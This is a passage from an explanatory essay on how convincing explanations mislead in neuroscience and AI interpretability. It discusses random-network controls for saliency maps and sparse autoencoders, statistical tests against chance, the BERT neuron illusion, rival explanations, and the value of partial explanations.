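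*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results for 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience led novices and students to rate bad explanations higher. It did not have this effect on experts, who rated good explanations lower when irrelevant neuroscience was added.

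*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports that early attempts to repeat the 2008 study's result mostly failed. In its experiments, people judged the same neuroscience study sound or poor depending on whether the result agreed with their beliefs. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) points out that the 2008 study used no pictures of brains, though many people cite it as evidence that such pictures are persuasive. It finds little support for the idea that they have a special influence.

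The effect of neuroscience in the text has held up better. In a meta-analysis cited by Väth and colleagues, Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but statistically reliable effect among laypeople.

Väth and colleagues also ran two studies of their own. From 2008 to 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience made little difference to the bad explanation, which averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it, but lowered the good explanation's average from 0.83 to 0.28.

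The second study used all 18 findings and had 430 online participants, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Less expert participants rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank with expertise. The irrelevant neuroscience did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones.

More worryingly, the quality of the explanation mattered little. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones were restatements that explained nothing. Some of the experts rated these restatements 2 or 3. Many people apparently don't notice when an explanation is empty, whether or not it mentions neuroscience.

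*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also prefer explanations that are longer, name more causes, or add an uninformative label for the thing being explained. A diagram of many labeled features could appeal to people for all three reasons, even if it accounts for little of a model's behavior.

### Readable results from random networks

Researchers can test whether an interpretability result reflects anything a network learned by running the same method on a network with random weights. If the result looks just as good, it can't be evidence of learning.

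In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, by randomizing the classifier's weights. Some popular kinds of map barely changed. A map for a photograph of a bird could still show the bird's outline, which came from the photograph, although the network could no longer recognize birds. Anyone who judged the map by whether it highlighted the bird would have been satisfied with it. Other kinds of map did change, so the test separated better methods from worse ones.

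Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and several randomized versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they used the model's weights from before training.

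Researchers trained SAEs on the activations of every version of the models, both trained and random, and a language model described 100 features from each SAE. They scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, and measures of reconstruction were often similar too. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer transformers.

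Another control suggests that the readable features come from each token having the same embedding, the list of numbers a model starts with for that token, every time it appears. Heap and colleagues gave every token in a trained model a new random embedding at each appearance, and the fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. A random network, by contrast, still gives the same word similar activations whenever it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for "river" in a network that has learned nothing about rivers.

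To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the passages that activate it most. A feature active on only one token has an H of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an H of 3 bits. H rose in the later layers of trained models, as we would expect if the features there were more abstract, but mostly stayed low in random models.

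The description "active on the word 'river'" may therefore be correct for both networks, but it doesn't show what training added. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract the features are. They don't conclude that SAE features are meaningless. A readable description can also be false, as with the natural language autoencoder that kept a high FVE while nearly all its claims were implausible.

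### Testing an explanation against chance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions those people felt. The standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some whose signal seemed to track the photographs. With 10,000 spots and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm at each, about 10 will appear active even if none are.

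Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, think interpretability has a similar problem. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that could have come out differently, and testing it against random networks. Researchers choose a score T for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then apply the same method to B randomized versions of the network and calculate

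p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the real one. With 20 random networks (B = 20), the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one random network matches the real one, the result fails the test at that threshold, so researchers need more than 20 to detect modest differences.

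Méloux and colleagues tested probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Probes on every layer told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing would. But none did significantly better than probes on randomized versions of BERT. A likely reason is that a random network's activations still depend on which words are in the review, so the probe itself can learn that "awful" is a bad sign.

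Some probe results do pass this test. When probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, they did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks, though this margin was much smaller than the margin over a simple guess. In Pythia-160M, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the final layers clearly passed. For that test, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the later parts of the model. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, so a comparison with a fully random network would have overstated what the later layers added.

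Méloux and colleagues consider this control a very low bar. An explanation that passes it reflects something about the trained network but may still identify the wrong cause.

### Neurons whose meaning changed with the text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found convincing meanings for neurons in a trained network, but the meanings disappeared when the researchers switched to different text. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer, treated each number as a neuron, and interpreted each neuron by reading the ten sentences that activated it most.

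Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active for those about the meaning of songs. In one set of passages from Wikipedia, it was most active for sentences that began with dates. In novels, it was most active for sentences about someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have been sure what the neuron meant, and would probably have been wrong.

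To measure how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Some of the top examples came from neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 80% |
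| Most active for a random direction | 82% |
| Random selection | 14% |

The patterns were real, since random sentences rarely had any. But random directions had patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern isn't evidence that a neuron has a special role. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions, so the topic of the furthest sentences differs from one collection to the next.

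Some of a neuron's meaning does carry over from one collection of text to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. They found such a trend for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in one Wikipedia collection. About 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both, compared with the roughly 3% we would expect if the two collections were unrelated.

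Catching this mistake requires testing the explanation on a different kind of text, because more text from the same source would only have confirmed it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does a version of this by drawing the prompts that activate each neuron most from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It also studies only neurons that promote a particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest values only in one kind of text, and it didn't examine what neurons do at lower values.

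### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even an explanation that survives random networks and fresh data may have rivals that survive them too. Méloux and colleagues think this is the deeper problem. They describe an interpretability task as a choice of three things, which are the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e is

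L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable, and enough data will reveal that explanation. If several tie, more data of the same kind can't decide between them.

In networks small enough to test every candidate explanation, researchers can check whether more than one passes. Méloux and colleagues did this in an earlier 2025 study, using two common strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts, and the other is to start with a possible algorithm and look for parts of the network that match it. Both strategies produced several incompatible explanations that passed the same tests, even with random networks.

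A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two intermediate units, which take these values:

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher concludes that a network outputs 1 when both units are 1, while another concludes that it outputs 1 when the two units agree. Both explanations are right about every possible input, so running the network on more examples can't show which is correct. They differ only when both units are 0, which never happens in normal use. Setting both inputs to 1 and switching off unit 1 leaves both units at 0. The output is then 0 if the first researcher is right and 1 if the second is.

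A rival explanation is therefore a useful check, because it shows which experiment is missing. Without the second researcher, nobody would have had a reason to test that case. The problem also arises in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of two teams that published incompatible explanations of the same model.

Redundancy in a model, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, also creates rival explanations, because circuits that rely on different mechanisms can be equally faithful.

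Méloux and colleagues don't expect every network to have a single correct explanation. Predicting a model's answers may require a different explanation than changing them. But once researchers have chosen the questions and the measure of error, they can report how many explanations fit equally well, as clinical researchers report a margin of error.

### A chip that engineers already understood

In most networks, nobody knows the true mechanism, so it is hard to tell whether a convincing explanation is correct. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this difficulty by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers designed the chip, so they know exactly how it works.

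The chip's "behaviors" were three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling some transistors stopped one game from running but not the other two. The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed each perform a simple operation that isn't specific to the game. But someone who saw only the results of disabling them could easily conclude that they are responsible for *Donkey Kong*.

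"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a chip running video games. It found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel the chip had drawn, although the transistors had no direct role in representing brightness. Overall, the methods found real structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

Disabling a transistor is an ablation, so researchers who study circuits in models can make the same mistake. An ablation can correctly show that a behavior depends on a part, and researchers can still misdescribe what the part does. Testing more games would have exposed the mistake here, because other programs would probably have needed some of the same transistors. Interpretability researchers have since built similar checks for their own methods, such as the transformer with compiled weights that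 Miller and colleagues used and the model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit.

### The use of a partial explanation

Researchers need not discard explanations that account for little. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil describes ordinary people's understanding of the world as coarse and full of gaps, and notes that scientists' understanding may not be so different. Science works anyway, which Keil attributes to how scientists learn to use the understanding they have.

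In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) adds that every scientific explanation is incomplete, because most events have many causes that only work in combination. A short circuit can cause a house fire only if something nearby can burn. It may be the true cause of one fire but explain few fires overall, because most start in other ways. Heck thinks scientists can avoid fooling themselves by treating explanations as provisional and trying to refute them. Preregistration and formal models help because they make it harder to adjust an explanation after seeing the result.

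The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small is a partial explanation that led to useful experiments. It reproduces few of the model's errors, but Wang and colleagues used it to predict correctly that a second mention of "Mary" would mislead the model. Their prediction could have been wrong, whereas the newspaper stories about large market moves were never tested this way because journalists wrote them after the moves.

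The circuit's failures were also useful, because they led Zhang and colleagues to the influence of the object in the sentence. A vaguer explanation, such as "the model keeps track of who is who", would have fit all of the model's errors and given the researchers nothing to investigate.
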